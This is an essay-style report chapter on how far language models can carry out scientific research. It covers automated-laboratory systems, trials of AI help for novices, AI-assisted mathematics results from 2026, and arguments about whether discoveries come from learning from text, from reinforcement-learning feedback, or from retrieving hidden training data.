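The model writes a protocol, such as a list of liquids to mix and a time to heat them. Software turns the protocol into instrument commands, which might move a set volume from one tube to another or run a heater for ten minutes. The instruments measure the result, and the software puts the measurement into the model's context. The model uses it to revise the protocol, and the process repeats.

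Writing commands for a laboratory robot requires knowing both the experiment and the robot, and few people know both. At Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, a scientist and an engineer can spend weeks working out the steps for one experiment, according to AZoM's *Open Source AutoLabs Tool Speeds Battery Science Innovation at PNNL*. The laboratory's AutoLabs software uses a language model to write the steps and check them for mistakes such as inconsistent units. R&D World's *PNNL's self-correcting AI AutoLabs still needs an expert in the loop* reports that the instructions for four of five test experiments loaded successfully every time, but the robot could fully execute only two of the five.

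The model loses more information when the results come back. A chemist at the bench may smell a leaking solvent, see a liquid turn cloudy or feel that a powder is damp, but the model gets only what someone has set up an instrument to record. If two different events produce the same reading, the model can't tell them apart by reasoning about that reading. A yield monitor on the harvester would give the soybean grower's model twelve numbers, and a low one could mean that the nitrogen did nothing or that deer had eaten the end of the strip.

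### Coscientist

*Autonomous chemical research with large language models* (Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues, 2023) describes Coscientist, the first well-known system to run this loop with GPT-4. GPT-4 acted as a planner with four commands, which let it search the web, run Python code, look up the documentation for laboratory equipment, and start an experiment.

In the main test, Coscientist had to carry out two standard reactions, the Suzuki and Sonogashira couplings, which join carbon atoms using a palladium catalyst. It had a liquid-dispensing robot stocked with both suitable and unsuitable ingredients. Its planner looked up the reactions, chose the right ingredients, calculated the volumes and wrote the robot's program. The planner first used the wrong name for a command that operates a combined heater and shaker, then consulted the documentation and corrected the program.

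The robot dispensed the liquids. People moved the plates by hand but made none of the decisions. Chemical analysis found the expected product of each reaction. The heater was released after GPT-4's training data ended, so the model learned to operate it from text in its context. This supports P3 as well as P5. But chemists already knew both reactions well, and about half the web pages that Coscientist retrieved came from Wikipedia.

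Two smaller tests show how such a system's observation differs from a person's. In one, Coscientist had to work out where the red, yellow and blue liquids were on a plate, which a person could see at a glance. It took samples, requested measurements of how they absorbed light, and wrote code to analyse the data. It got the answer, but only after being prompted to think through how different colours absorb light. In the other, a remote commercial laboratory ran Coscientist's code to analyse a caffeine sample, and an air bubble went into the instrument with the sample. Boiko and colleagues concluded that remote laboratories need automated quality control.

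They also had GPT-4 search for the conditions that gave a reaction its highest yield, and its choices improved as it received more results. The yields came from published tables, so this part tested its reasoning and not its access to a laboratory. In *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools*, Bran, Cox and colleagues (2024) report that ChemCrow, a GPT-4 system from the same period with 18 chemistry tools, planned and carried out the physical synthesis of an insect repellent and three catalysts.

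### Drug pairs for breast cancer cells

In *Scientific hypothesis generation by large language models*, Abdel-Rehim, Zenil and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4 for new pairs of affordable drugs that would harm a standard line of breast cancer cells more than non-cancerous breast cells. Unlike Coscientist's couplings, which had known outcomes, these pairs might not work. GPT-4 proposed 12 pairs, all made up of drugs for other conditions, such as malaria and high cholesterol. The researchers could not find any of the pairs in the cancer literature.

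The researchers tested the pairs in an automated laboratory and gave each one a synergy score. A positive score means the pair had more effect than the stronger of its two drugs alone. Five of the 12 pairs scored above zero, and three of these, at 4.83, 3.29 and 2.49, also beat both positive controls, which were pairs of established breast cancer drugs. The controls were fairly easy to beat. GPT-4 had chosen them, and they scored only 1.02 and −2.59, since two drugs can each work well without adding much to each other.

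GPT-4 then received a summary of the results and proposed four more pairs. Three had positive scores (1.81, 1.53 and 0.56) and the fourth scored −2.49. Three out of four is a better rate than the earlier five out of 12, but it doesn't show that GPT-4 learned from the results. If each new pair had the same 5 in 12 chance of success, at least three of the four would succeed about 20 per cent of the time. Testing randomly chosen pairs would also have helped, by showing how often such drugs work together without GPT-4's advice.

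The highest-scoring pair included itraconazole, a drug for fungal infections, and GPT-4's explanation was that the drug disrupts cell membranes. Itraconazole does this in fungi by blocking production of a substance that human cells don't make. When Abdel-Rehim and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether mammalian cells make this substance, it correctly said that they don't, though it had not used this fact in its explanation. In a final query, GPT-4 also recommended a pair that had scored below zero in the first round.

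Laboratory testing made these mistakes less harmful, because GPT-4's reason for proposing a pair doesn't affect whether the pair gets a positive score. Abdel-Rehim and colleagues even suggest that what a model makes up can be a useful hypothesis if someone tests it.

### Robots and people in the newer systems

OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) describes a project in which GPT-5 planned experiments and people carried them out. The aim was to improve a routine procedure for copying DNA in bacteria. For one stage of the procedure, GPT-5 proposed eight to ten variations in each of five rounds, and scientists at the company Red Queen Bio tested them and returned the results. For the other stage, it made 13 proposals in a single round.

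The best changes together yielded 79 times as many correct copies from the same amount of DNA. Most of the gain came from a simple change in handling the cells, which alone improved the result 36-fold. Biologists generally avoid such handling because they think the cells are too fragile. A more inventive change, using two proteins that OpenAI believes nobody had combined in this kind of method, improved the result 2.6-fold. Many of the other promising reactions did less well when the scientists repeated them, as one would expect of reactions chosen for high results in single measurements.

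A robot then ran one of the improved protocols alongside the standard one. The improvement was 2.13-fold, close to the 2.39-fold people had measured, although the robot grew only about a tenth as many bacterial colonies. The comparison still showed which protocol was better because the robot's much poorer technique affected both. Nafziger's grower relies on the same principle when driving the machine down the untreated strips.

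Robots did most of the handling in OpenAI's project with Ginkgo Bioworks, which runs a laboratory that customers control through software. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, by Smith, Wong and colleagues, describes six rounds of experiments over six months. GPT-5 had to find a cheaper way to make a protein in a mixture of DNA, lysate (the contents of broken-up cells) and other ingredients. It designed 480 plates with nearly 30,000 different mixtures. The robots prepared each mixture and measured how brightly the protein glowed, and software returned the data to GPT-5 for the next round.

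The cost of the protein fell by 40 per cent compared with the best published result:

| | Best earlier result | Cheapest new mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per litre of mixture | $1,676 | about $1,283 |
| Protein per litre | 2.4 g | 3.04 g |
| Cost per gram of protein | $698 | $422 |

Michael Jewett, whose laboratory had achieved the earlier result, called this "a pretty big deal" in Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*. But the 40 per cent was the result of work by the project's staff as well as GPT-5. Most of the saving per litre came from using less lysate and DNA, and Smith and colleagues list these smaller amounts as standard for their reactions, so people probably chose them. Between rounds, Ginkgo's staff also improved the lysate and changed the DNA, which may have raised the yield.

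GPT-5's suggestions for new ingredients are clearer evidence of its own judgement. Before it had access to the paper from Jewett's laboratory, it proposed several of the ingredients that had made that laboratory's recipe cheap.

GPT-5 also criticised the data in its notes, because identical mixtures on the same plate were giving very different results. The model had only the measurements and could not look at the liquids. Ginkgo's staff tested by hand which solutions were forming solids and how accurately the machine dispensed them. They then changed several solutions, and the typical variation fell to 17 per cent, from more than 40 per cent on some early plates.

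Before each experiment, software rejected designs that the robots could not carry out. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) calls such designs "paper experiments". Only two of the 480 plates had basic flaws. On one of them, GPT-5 had divided by a million instead of a thousand when converting units, so every mixture contained only two sugars and produced no protein. A reading of zero cannot distinguish a bad recipe from one the robot never made.

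Later in 2026, Google and the company Molecule.one used the model Gemini 4 Argon to look for a new chemical reaction, according to RBC-Ukraine's *ШІ наближає "інопланетну науку"*. The system took half an hour to plan 384 experiments, which chemists then checked and corrected. Most of the experiments failed because two of the substances were incompatible, which neither the chemists nor the AI had noticed. One experiment that left out one of these substances worked, so the chemists and the AI replaced that substance and changed the conditions. Of the next 96 attempts, 37 produced the compound they wanted.

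AutoDNA, a system from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, coordinates more than 20 kinds of instrument. Nakamura (2026) reports in *AIは、実験室でどこまで働けるか* that the system stored digital data in DNA and read it back without errors, using 11,382 instrument operations.

A yeast laboratory at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden gives its language model a smaller role. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments, run them*, the hypotheses come mainly from a program that searches for logical rules, much as in the robot scientists Adam and Eve. The language model helps design the experiments and writes the instructions for the robots. This limits the damage from any unsupported claims the language model makes.

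Across these projects, machines have taken over much of the repetitive handling, but people still supply and maintain the laboratory:

| Project | Physical work by machines | Work by people |
|---|---|---|
| Coscientist | Dispensing and mixing | Moving plates |
| Copying DNA in bacteria | One comparison of two protocols | All the bench work in GPT-5's rounds |
| Cheaper protein | Dispensing, incubation and measurement | Writing the robots' protocols, preparing and loading materials, improving the lysate and DNA |
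| AutoDNA | More than 11,000 operations on many instruments | Restocking and maintenance |

### Can written advice replace trained hands?

Most laboratories don't have such robots, so a model would have to tell a person what to do. Whether this works depends on how much of a manual skill a beginner can pick up from instructions.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether language models help novices do laboratory work. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading language models of mid-2025, and 76 to use only the internet. For eight weeks, participants worked without a teacher on tasks such as measuring small volumes and keeping cells alive. The assessors did not know which group a sample came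 from.

Four people with the models (5.2 per cent) and five without them (6.6 per cent) completed the three core tasks. So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. In the cell culture task, 68.8 per cent succeeded with the models and 55.3 per cent without them, but the difference was just short of statistical significance. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that the models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. People with the models also tended to get further through the tasks, even when they did not finish.

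Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. A video shows how someone holds a tube or what healthy cells look like, details that written steps may leave out. People who used the models more did no better at cell culture than people who used them less.

In Hong and colleagues' trial, more than half of the participants without access to language models learned to culture cells. The researchers had expected this to be difficult because biologists usually learn it from a mentor. Public material and weeks of practice can therefore replace some hands-on teaching, but the trial couldn't measure how much because no group had a teacher.

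In a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, ten employees with no laboratory experience attempted a routine three-day task with bacteria. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) report that three of the five people with OpenAI's o1 succeeded on their first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. After a second attempt, the totals were four with the model and three without it, although the paper's separate counts for the internet-only group add up to two. Experts also helped people who got stuck. The groups were so small that the difference could easily be due to chance.

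While preparing the study, Romero-Severson and colleagues tried a version of ChatGPT that could use video and sound. It often gave instructions to press a red button on equipment that had none. The model apparently drew on general information about laboratory equipment without recognizing what was in front of the user. Switching to o1, which used only text, seemed to solve the problem, but its long answers slowed people down.

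Models have improved a great deal since both trials, and a late-2026 model might give better advice. But if the beginner's main obstacle is a lack of manual skill, a more knowledgeable model will help less than a robot or more practice.

### Does research need a body?

Some people think that a model would need a body to do research, not just access to instruments. *Do It Like Darwin*, an online essay that opposes this view, summarises two arguments for it. The first is that an AI without senses or the ability to act can work only from old measurements. The second, from Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind, is that language models lack the sensory experience people draw on when they form new basic assumptions. On his account, a model could make improvements within a framework that people had built but could never create a new one.

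The first argument shows only that a model needs instruments, which several systems now have. Zahavy's argument is harder to answer, because people set the goal and supplied the framework in all the laboratory projects above. But his proposed remedy is a simulated laboratory where a system could see the physical consequences of its thought experiments, so he does not require a body either.

The essay's counterexample is Charles Darwin. Geologists had already argued that small changes add up over immense periods, and breeders had produced very different dogs and pigeons by choosing which animals to breed. According to the essay, someone could have combined these ideas into the theory of natural selection without doing any new experiments. Commenters replied that Darwin had collected a great deal of evidence himself, including geological evidence, and that the theory seems obvious only in hindsight.

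Even if the essay is right about Darwin, the example covers only forming a theory. Breeders and geologists had made the observations by handling animals and rocks, and other scientists later spent decades testing the theory. A model might do the theorist's part from text alone, but research as a whole would still need P5.

Unplanned observations are a better reason to have a body in the laboratory. Semmelweis got his decisive clue from a colleague's fatal injury, which was not part of any planned comparison. Instruments record what someone has decided to measure, whereas a person in the room may notice something else. Cameras and extra sensors can reduce this advantage, but someone has to decide where to put them, and the model has to recognise what matters in the images. People in the room also miss things, as the chemists at Molecule.one did.

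P5 therefore holds best where people already know what to measure and a machine can do the handling. Access to instruments then seems to be enough, provided someone keeps the laboratory running. P5 is less certain where success depends on manual skill that no robot has, or on noticing something that nobody planned to record.

### Time and materials

Faster planning shortens only the planning part of a project. Suppose the soybean grower spends four weeks designing and analysing a trial, and the crop takes 22 weeks to grow. A model that did the design and analysis instantly would shorten the project from 26 weeks to 22. Gemini's half-hour plan was likewise part of a project that took about a month.

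Automated laboratories can save time by running many experiments at once. Asharq Al-Awsat's *حين يختار المختبر تجربته التالية… الذكاء الاصطناعي يدخل صميم الاكتشاف* describes one that made and measured 120 samples of a light-emitting material in 12 hours. It also reports that algorithms now propose ideas faster than laboratories can test them, so promising candidates pile up until someone can prepare and measure samples.

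Working quickly can also change the result. Ginkgo's robots used mixtures of 20 microlitres, less than an ordinary drop, in small wells where oxygen is scarce. The mixture that made the cheapest protein in larger tubes yielded 3.04 grams per litre there but only 0.29 in the wells. This was the lowest yield in the wells among the six best mixtures, so ranking them by the robots' measurements alone would have put it last.

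Fast results still need checking. A 2023 paper reported that the A-Lab, an automated materials laboratory, had made dozens of new materials in 17 days. According to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?*, the paper later needed a correction after outside researchers questioned whether the materials were new.

Smith and colleagues found that supplies, rather than staff, accounted for most of the cost of experiments in an automated laboratory, so replacing a human planner with a model leaves most of that cost unchanged. A better model can still reduce the cost by choosing more informative experiments, so that fewer are needed. But when the next experiment depends on a result, the model has to wait for it. Ginkgo's robots completed six rounds of experiments in six months, whereas six rounds of soybean trials would take six years at one harvest a year.

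## Learning from text and learning from results

In 2025 the AI researcher Cole Wyeth wrote that language models had made "precisely zero novel connections or insights in any area of science". Wyeth accepted that they could solve unfamiliar problems by standard methods, but thought they could not do original research. Abram Demski, another AI researcher, found it plausible that Wyeth was wrong and asked readers of an online forum for counterexamples. A good counterexample would be an insight that had helped a scientific or mathematical project and did not seem to be in the training data.

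Demski suspected that models piece together a picture of the world from scattered facts, and that this picture could include things nobody had written down. In an experiment Demski cited, researchers gave a model extra training on only the distances between an unnamed city and other cities. The model could then identify the unnamed city as Paris. Demski admitted that the case was artificial, since people already knew the answer.

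Demski had also heard, second-hand, of a chemist who couldn't get one step of a synthesis to work. A model explained what was probably going wrong and suggested a change that fixed it, and the chemist could not find the idea published anywhere. Readers offered better-documented cases, but each had a weakness:

- Google DeepMind's FunSearch found a set of 512 points in an eight-dimensional grid with no three in a line. To do so, it had a language model write millions of programs and kept the few that worked.
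- Models helping the mathematician Robert Ghrist and two colleagues proposed an interesting conjecture and found a more elegant proof of it than theirs. The models also wrote many wrong proofs, and the mathematicians had already proved the conjecture themselves.
- Google's AI co-scientist proposed a hypothesis that a research team had confirmed but not yet published. However, the system had apparently been working from a related paper by the same team.

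People had chosen these problems, supplied hints or picked the good answers, so it was hard to say whose insight it was. RAND expected arguments about this to go on for years, but thought discoveries might come first in pure mathematics, because a computer can check a proof.

### Mathematics in 2026

In April 2026 Liam Price, who has no formal training in mathematics, used ChatGPT to solve one of the more than 1,000 problems collected by Paul Erdős. Nature reports that the solution's strategy surprised specialists. ChatGPT's explanation was so poor that an expert had to work out what it meant. In Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* (2026), Terence Tao calls the result "a new way to think about large numbers and their anatomy". Tao and the mathematician Jared Lichtman shortened the proof and saw other uses for its main idea, but Tao thought it was too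 early to judge the idea's long-term importance.

The next month, a model from OpenAI disproved a much better-known conjecture by Erdős. Daniel Litt, a mathematician who helped check the proof, called it the only interesting result AI had so far produced autonomously, according to The Intrinsic Perspective's *Dumbo Could Already Fly*.

By September that description was out of date. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems asks whether a fluid that starts out smoothly can reach unlimited speeds in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can. In the proof, a smooth force acts on a fluid at rest and creates a vortex that shrinks and speeds up without limit, although its energy stays finite. About 10,000 agents running on an unreleased model found the proof in 88 hours.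 GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write it in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

OpenAI's staff steered this work. They told some groups of agents to prove that solutions always stay smooth and others to prove the opposite. After about 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without friction, the staff moved more agents to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. The staff also passed useful ideas between groups.

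In October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on problems in many areas of mathematics. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, and the manuscripts form 372 families of related results. If each family answers one problem, the model made progress on about 9 per cent. Most results came from one fixed procedure and used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that nearly every manuscript came from a single prompt to a single agent, so people guided the model much less than they had with Navier–Stokes.

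About 42 per cent of the main results came with a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Errors soon turned up among the rest. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI withdrew three papers the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Later that month, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus.

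On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge found the proof by working with the company's model Claude. The Lean version runs to 17 million lines, and Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* reports that two independent groups confirmed it the following day.

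Language models have now contributed some novel insights, however much of the credit belongs to people. Wyeth had changed position before most of these results, admitting to having underestimated how far reasoning models could go. In particular, Wyeth had doubted that reinforcement learning would work with the same techniques as text prediction. If the success of reinforcement learning led to the discoveries, they don't straightforwardly confirm an argument about learning from text.

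### Where discovery has sped up

Famous results can misrepresent the overall pace of discovery. In August 2026 METR published *How much has discovery accelerated?*, which counts public discoveries made with or without AI and checks whether the pace has changed since January.

| Field | Measure | Earlier pace | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software flaws | Flaws reported in cURL, a data-transfer program | 9 in 2025 | 36 by 24 June |
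| Software flaws | Flaws reported in OpenSSL, an encryption library | 6 in 2025 | 39 by 5 August |
| Mathematics | New combinatorics papers on a large preprint site | 368 a month in 2025 | 743 in July |
| Mathematics | Solutions to problems on a list by Ben Green | just under 2 a year | 3 by August, one of them partial |
| Optimisation | Playing strength of the chess program Stockfish | about 50 points a year | no faster |
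| Optimisation | Best proved bound on the cost of multiplying large matrices | six small improvements since 2010 | no new record |

METR concludes that discovery has accelerated sharply for software flaws and probably somewhat for mathematics, but not clearly for optimisation. Some of the additional software flaws found are minor. Of the 15 cURL flaws with a sign of AI involvement, 12 had the lowest severity rating, compared with 10 of the other 21. The number of papers is also a poor measure of their value. But METR made its count before the largest mathematical results. Only one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems had a solution in August, and three did by late November.

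Optimisation is the puzzling case, because a computer can measure almost immediately whether a program has become faster or stronger. If quick feedback were enough, discovery should have accelerated there too. METR suggests that people may have spent more on searching for software flaws, or that the data may be poor. It also suggests that some fields may be harder for models, perhaps because developers trained them less on those fields. AI companies may also be keeping their best optimisations secret.

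### Learning from a proof checker

As an example of reinforcement learning with a verifier, suppose a model has to prove that the sum of the first n odd numbers is always a perfect square. The first three sums are 1, 1 + 3 = 4 and 1 + 3 + 5 = 9.

The usual way to prove that the sum of the first n odd numbers is always a square is induction, which means proving the claim for the first case and then showing that each case implies the next. The second step fails here because knowing only that a sum is a square doesn't guarantee that adding an odd number gives another square. For example, 25 is a square, but 25 + 7 is not. The solution is to prove the stronger claim that the first n odd numbers add up to exactly n². The second step then works, because the next odd number is 2n + 1, and n² + 2n + 1 = (n + 1)².

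Training on this problem has three steps. The numbers are invented.

1. The model writes 1,000 proofs in Lean, choosing its tokens with some randomness so that the proofs differ. In 100 of them it starts with the stronger claim, and in 900 it tries induction on the original one.
2. Lean checks them all. It accepts 60 of the 100, since the others contain slips, and 36 of the 900, in which the model happened to reach the stronger claim later on.
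3. The training procedure adjusts the weights to make the 96 successful attempts more likely. In many versions it also makes the failures less likely.

The stronger claim came first in 10 per cent of all attempts but in 60 of the 96 successful ones, or 62.5 per cent. If p is the share of attempts that start this way, s their success rate and t the success rate of the others, the share among successful attempts is

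ps / (ps + (1 − p)t)

Suppose the update makes the model choose its starting point in exactly this proportion. A second round then raises the share from 62.5 to 96 per cent. The overall success rate rises from 9.6 per cent to 39 per cent after one round and 58 per cent after two. Real training makes smaller changes and spreads them over many problems.

Textbooks describe the trick of proving a stronger claim, but they can't list every problem on which it will help. Training on thousands of problems makes a model more likely to use the trick where it tends to lead to a proof and less likely to use it where it wastes effort. The model may develop a good sense of when to use it, although nobody has stated a rule and Lean checks only the finished proof. The model also learns from failed attempts, which published papers mostly leave out.

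The model still has to succeed occasionally before there is anything to reinforce. If each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of success, 1,000 attempts have about a 0.1 per cent chance of producing at least one success. Learning from text makes early successes more likely because it gives the model techniques to try. People also have to make sure that the Lean statement is the one they meant, or training will reward proofs of something else.

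Feedback can also come from sources other than proof checkers. In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six problems in that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, writing its proofs in ordinary language without tools. The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold* reports that OpenAI credited general-purpose reinforcement learning, and that the same training system had helped produce a software agent and a strong competitive programming system. This suggests that developers can use reinforcement learning well beyond formal proofs, though all these tasks had fairly clear standards of success.

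### The imitation ceiling

In *LLMs May Find It Hard to FOOM* ("FOOM" is slang for runaway self-improvement), Roger Dearnaley (2023) gave a reason to expect language models to stop improving not far above human level. Training on text rewards a model for accurately imitating whoever wrote it. A bigger model imitates an average writer more accurately, including the mistakes an average writer makes, and there is no text by anyone far more intelligent than people for it to imitate.

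Dearnaley conceded that such a model might write in one pass what took a group of people many drafts. Developers might also get it to extrapolate somewhat beyond the cleverest writers, perhaps to an IQ of 240, though Dearnaley doubted that such a high number means much. To go further, the model would have to write a new internet's worth of text at its own level for its successor to learn from. If text at that level takes k times as much computing per word, and the successor needs k times as many words, the total computing grows by a factor of k². For a model 2.4 times as capable as an average person, that is 5.76 times the computing needed to simulate the writing of the original internet, which developers never had to simulate because people had already written it. Some of the new text would also have to report real experiments.

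In a postscript, Dearnaley made an exception for mathematics, physical actions in simulated environments and perhaps coding. Computers can check answers in these fields quickly and reliably, so developers can generate good training data without people. Dearnaley doubted that this approach would extend to all of science and thought that vastly superhuman AI mathematicians might arrive long before equally able AI scientists in slower fields.

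The record since then fits this forecast fairly well. The most striking discoveries are mathematical results, followed by software flaws, which a tester can often confirm by making the program fail. In the laboratory projects, models mostly improved existing procedures. But the forecast doesn't explain why METR found no acceleration in optimisation.

The fit also doesn't prove that imitation has a ceiling near human level. A model that had learned only from text would have been trained on more mathematics than any mathematician has read, and developers can run thousands of copies at once. If all 10,000 agents had worked on Navier–Stokes for the full 88 hours, they would have worked 880,000 hours in total, which would take one person 440 years at 2,000 hours a year. The mathematician Jonathan Keating told Hindustan Times that people had "toyed with" many of the ideas in an earlier AI proof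 of a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. He thought they might have lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to combine them. So some results that look superhuman may come from applying familiar mathematics with unusual breadth and persistence.

### Text, feedback or forgotten papers

The discoveries have three possible explanations, and more than one may apply to the same proof. The models may have used methods they learned from text, as the argument in five premises requires. They may have relied on skill gained from feedback. Or they may have retrieved earlier work that nobody had noticed.

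The Navier–Stokes proof relied heavily on ideas from text. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces the proof's approach to Luis Martínez-Zoroa, whose 2021 dissertation departed from the computer-based methods most specialists were using. Martínez-Zoroa and Diego Córdoba build an infinite sequence of layers, each a well-behaved solution of the equations, and combine them into a solution whose speeds grow without limit. By 2023 they had done this for a frictionless version of the equations. But the combined layers needed an external force that was not smooth, and the prize problem requires a smooth one.

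OpenAI's agents found a way to keep the force smooth. They could have learned the layering technique in training or read about it in the stored copy of the internet that OpenAI gave them. In either case, they used a published method to solve a problem that its inventors had not solved, as P3 and P4 predict. It remains uncertain how they became good enough at choosing and checking steps to succeed.

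The geometry conjecture that OpenAI's model disproved in May shows where feedback may matter. It concerns the maximum number of pairs among n points in a plane that can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős believed this number grows only slightly faster than n. The model found arrangements in which it grows at least as fast as n^(1+ε) for some fixed ε > 0, and the mathematician Will Sawin then showed that ε can exceed 0.014.

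According to the Mathematical Association of America, the model worked with ideas that mathematicians had already explored and written about, but its assumption that Erdős was wrong was a crucial part of its contribution. A model that only imitated mathematicians might have followed them in trying to prove him right. Reinforcement learning has no such bias, because it rewards whatever passes the check. OpenAI describes the model as a general-purpose reasoning model, not one trained specifically for mathematics, so any habit of doubting conjectures that it gained from reinforcement learning would have come from a broader range of tasks. This is only a plausible explanation, since a model could also learn from text that famous conjectures sometimes turn out to be false.

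METR gives the feedback explanation some support. In April 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel could still ask why models that had memorised so much had not made a single discovery. METR mentions the shift from training on human text to training on checked results as one possible reason why this has since changed.

A model may solve a less famous problem by retrieving the answer, because lists of open problems can include some that have already been solved. Scientific American reports that in October 2025 the mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney came across an Erdős problem that seemed too straightforward to still be open. Problem 281, which Erdős and Ronald Graham posed in 1980, is a clearer case. Neel Somani solved it with an AI query, and another contributor then noticed that an obscure theorem immediately reduced it to a result from 1936. Erdős had helped prove that result but missed the connection.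 The AI's proof took a different route, through ergodic theory, so the existence of an earlier solution doesn't show that a model copied it.

A language model is very unlikely to have retrieved a complete proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had been trying to prove for more than 160 years. In March 2026, Tao said that a proof would need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. Keating's first impression was that the proof used quite different ideas from the earlier, weaker result.

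Zvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* reproduces Alpöge's announcement, which describes how Alpöge and Claude worked together. Alpöge planned to combine two ideas that already worked in a simplified setting, and found the corresponding situation for the real problem. Claude then "far outpaced" Alpöge. Among other things, it suggested how long a certain chain of mathematical transformations should be, a choice Alpöge expected to astonish other mathematicians. The proof is therefore strong evidence that a model can choose well at the frontier of mathematics, but a human expert had first guided it to the right approach.

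### Hidden training data

Mossel (2026), in *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism*, argues that nobody can currently tell whether such results come from reasoning or from reproducing other people's work without credit. Karl Popper held that a claim is scientific only if evidence could refute it. Mossel thinks claims of model reasoning fail this test because developers keep the training data secret. Even researchers with access to the data might find it hard to recognise an idea that appeared there in another language or in different terms.

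If people don't publish the transcripts of their work with a model, outsiders can't tell how much of an idea was in the prompts. Developers also keep updating their models, so a later attempt to repeat a discovery may use a different version. And a user who gets a response from a model that a result could not be found in the literature may announce the result as new.

Mossel wants the training code, a searchable copy of the training data, the model and the full transcript to be public for any discovery credited to AI. The training data matter most. None of the major commercial models come with them, though IBM has released the data for its Granite models.

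Before OpenAI's October release, an advisory group of mathematicians urged AI companies to disclose the model, prompts and computing behind each result, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. The release fell well short of this. OpenAI published estimates of the computing and summaries of some of the reasoning, but not the prompts, and the model remained unreleased. Andrew Sutherland of MIT told Scientific American that nobody should treat the claims about single prompts as verified until others can repeat the results. He also wants a list of the problems the model failed to solve.

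The missing prompts matter for P4 as well. Infobae reports that several mathematicians suspected that the model, rather than anyone at OpenAI, had come up with some of the questions, because these were very specific or went against what experts believed. If they are right, the model did some of the work that people usually do for such systems. The prompts would help to show whether it did.

The Navier–Stokes proof also raises a question about training data. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had been working on closely related problems with Alpöge, partly using OpenAI's models, and appeared to suggest that OpenAI had benefited from this work. OpenAI replies that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the work before its release, and that the two sets of proofs differ significantly. It thinks it unlikely, but can't rule out, that anonymised data from the pair's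 use of its products helped improve its models. If it did, the model may have learned from experts' work in progress, a kind of knowledge that publications leave out.

Mossel is right that outsiders need more information, but anyone who finds an earlier proof can refute the claim that a result is new, even without the training data. For a famous problem, many experts have the knowledge and motive to look for one. If they keep failing to find one, it becomes less likely that the model retrieved the whole proof. This argument is weaker for the hundreds of obscure results, which few people will check, and for single steps inside a long proof.

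Reasoning and retrieval can also occur together. A mathematician who proves a theorem with a technique from someone else's dissertation has done both. P3 and P4 require a model to take methods from text. Retrieval counts against the argument only if the text already contained the solution, or a combination of methods so close to it that the model had little left to choose.

### Tests that could tell them apart

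Mossel suggests comparing how well models answer questions about older and newer knowledge. Researchers would match problems for difficulty, half of them solved before the model's training data ended and half solved later. A model that mostly retrieves should do much worse on the later half. Two tests of research judgement described earlier partly did this. TasteVal set new problems, on which the best model did at least as well as the experts, and rTaste used papers from the previous few months. Those results are hard to explain by retrieval, but they don't show how much the models learned from text and how much from feedback.

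To isolate the effect of text, developers could train a model only on writing from before a known discovery and see whether it makes the discovery. Dan Cohen imagines such a model trained on all the books and articles that existed by 1966. A cut-off of 1857 would test the claim that someone could have worked out natural selection from what geologists and breeders had already written. Researchers could find out what the model had read by searching its training text.

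Success would be strong evidence for the argument, provided no later ideas had leaked into the training text or the questions. A modern edition of a Victorian book may have an introduction that mentions Darwin, and even asking whether nature selects among animals as breeders do would give away much of the answer. Failure would be weaker evidence against the argument, because far less text survives from before 1857 than modern models learn from, and the model might be too weak. Researchers would also have to avoid reinforcement learning on modern problems, which could teach the model modern habits of thought.

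The effect of feedback is easier to isolate, because developers can keep a copy of a model from before reinforcement learning. They would give both versions the same problems and tools, and many attempts at each problem. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The invented model that learned to prove things about odd numbers started with a success rate of 9.6 per cent and reached 58 per cent after two rounds. On a single attempt, the trained version succeeds about six times as often as the original. With 50 attempts each, the original has a 99 per cent chance of at least one success and the trained version is almost certain of one. Here, the ability came from the earlier training, and feedback made it more reliable. If the original had failed in a million attempts at a problem that the trained version often solved,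 feedback would, for practical purposes, have taught the model something that text had not.

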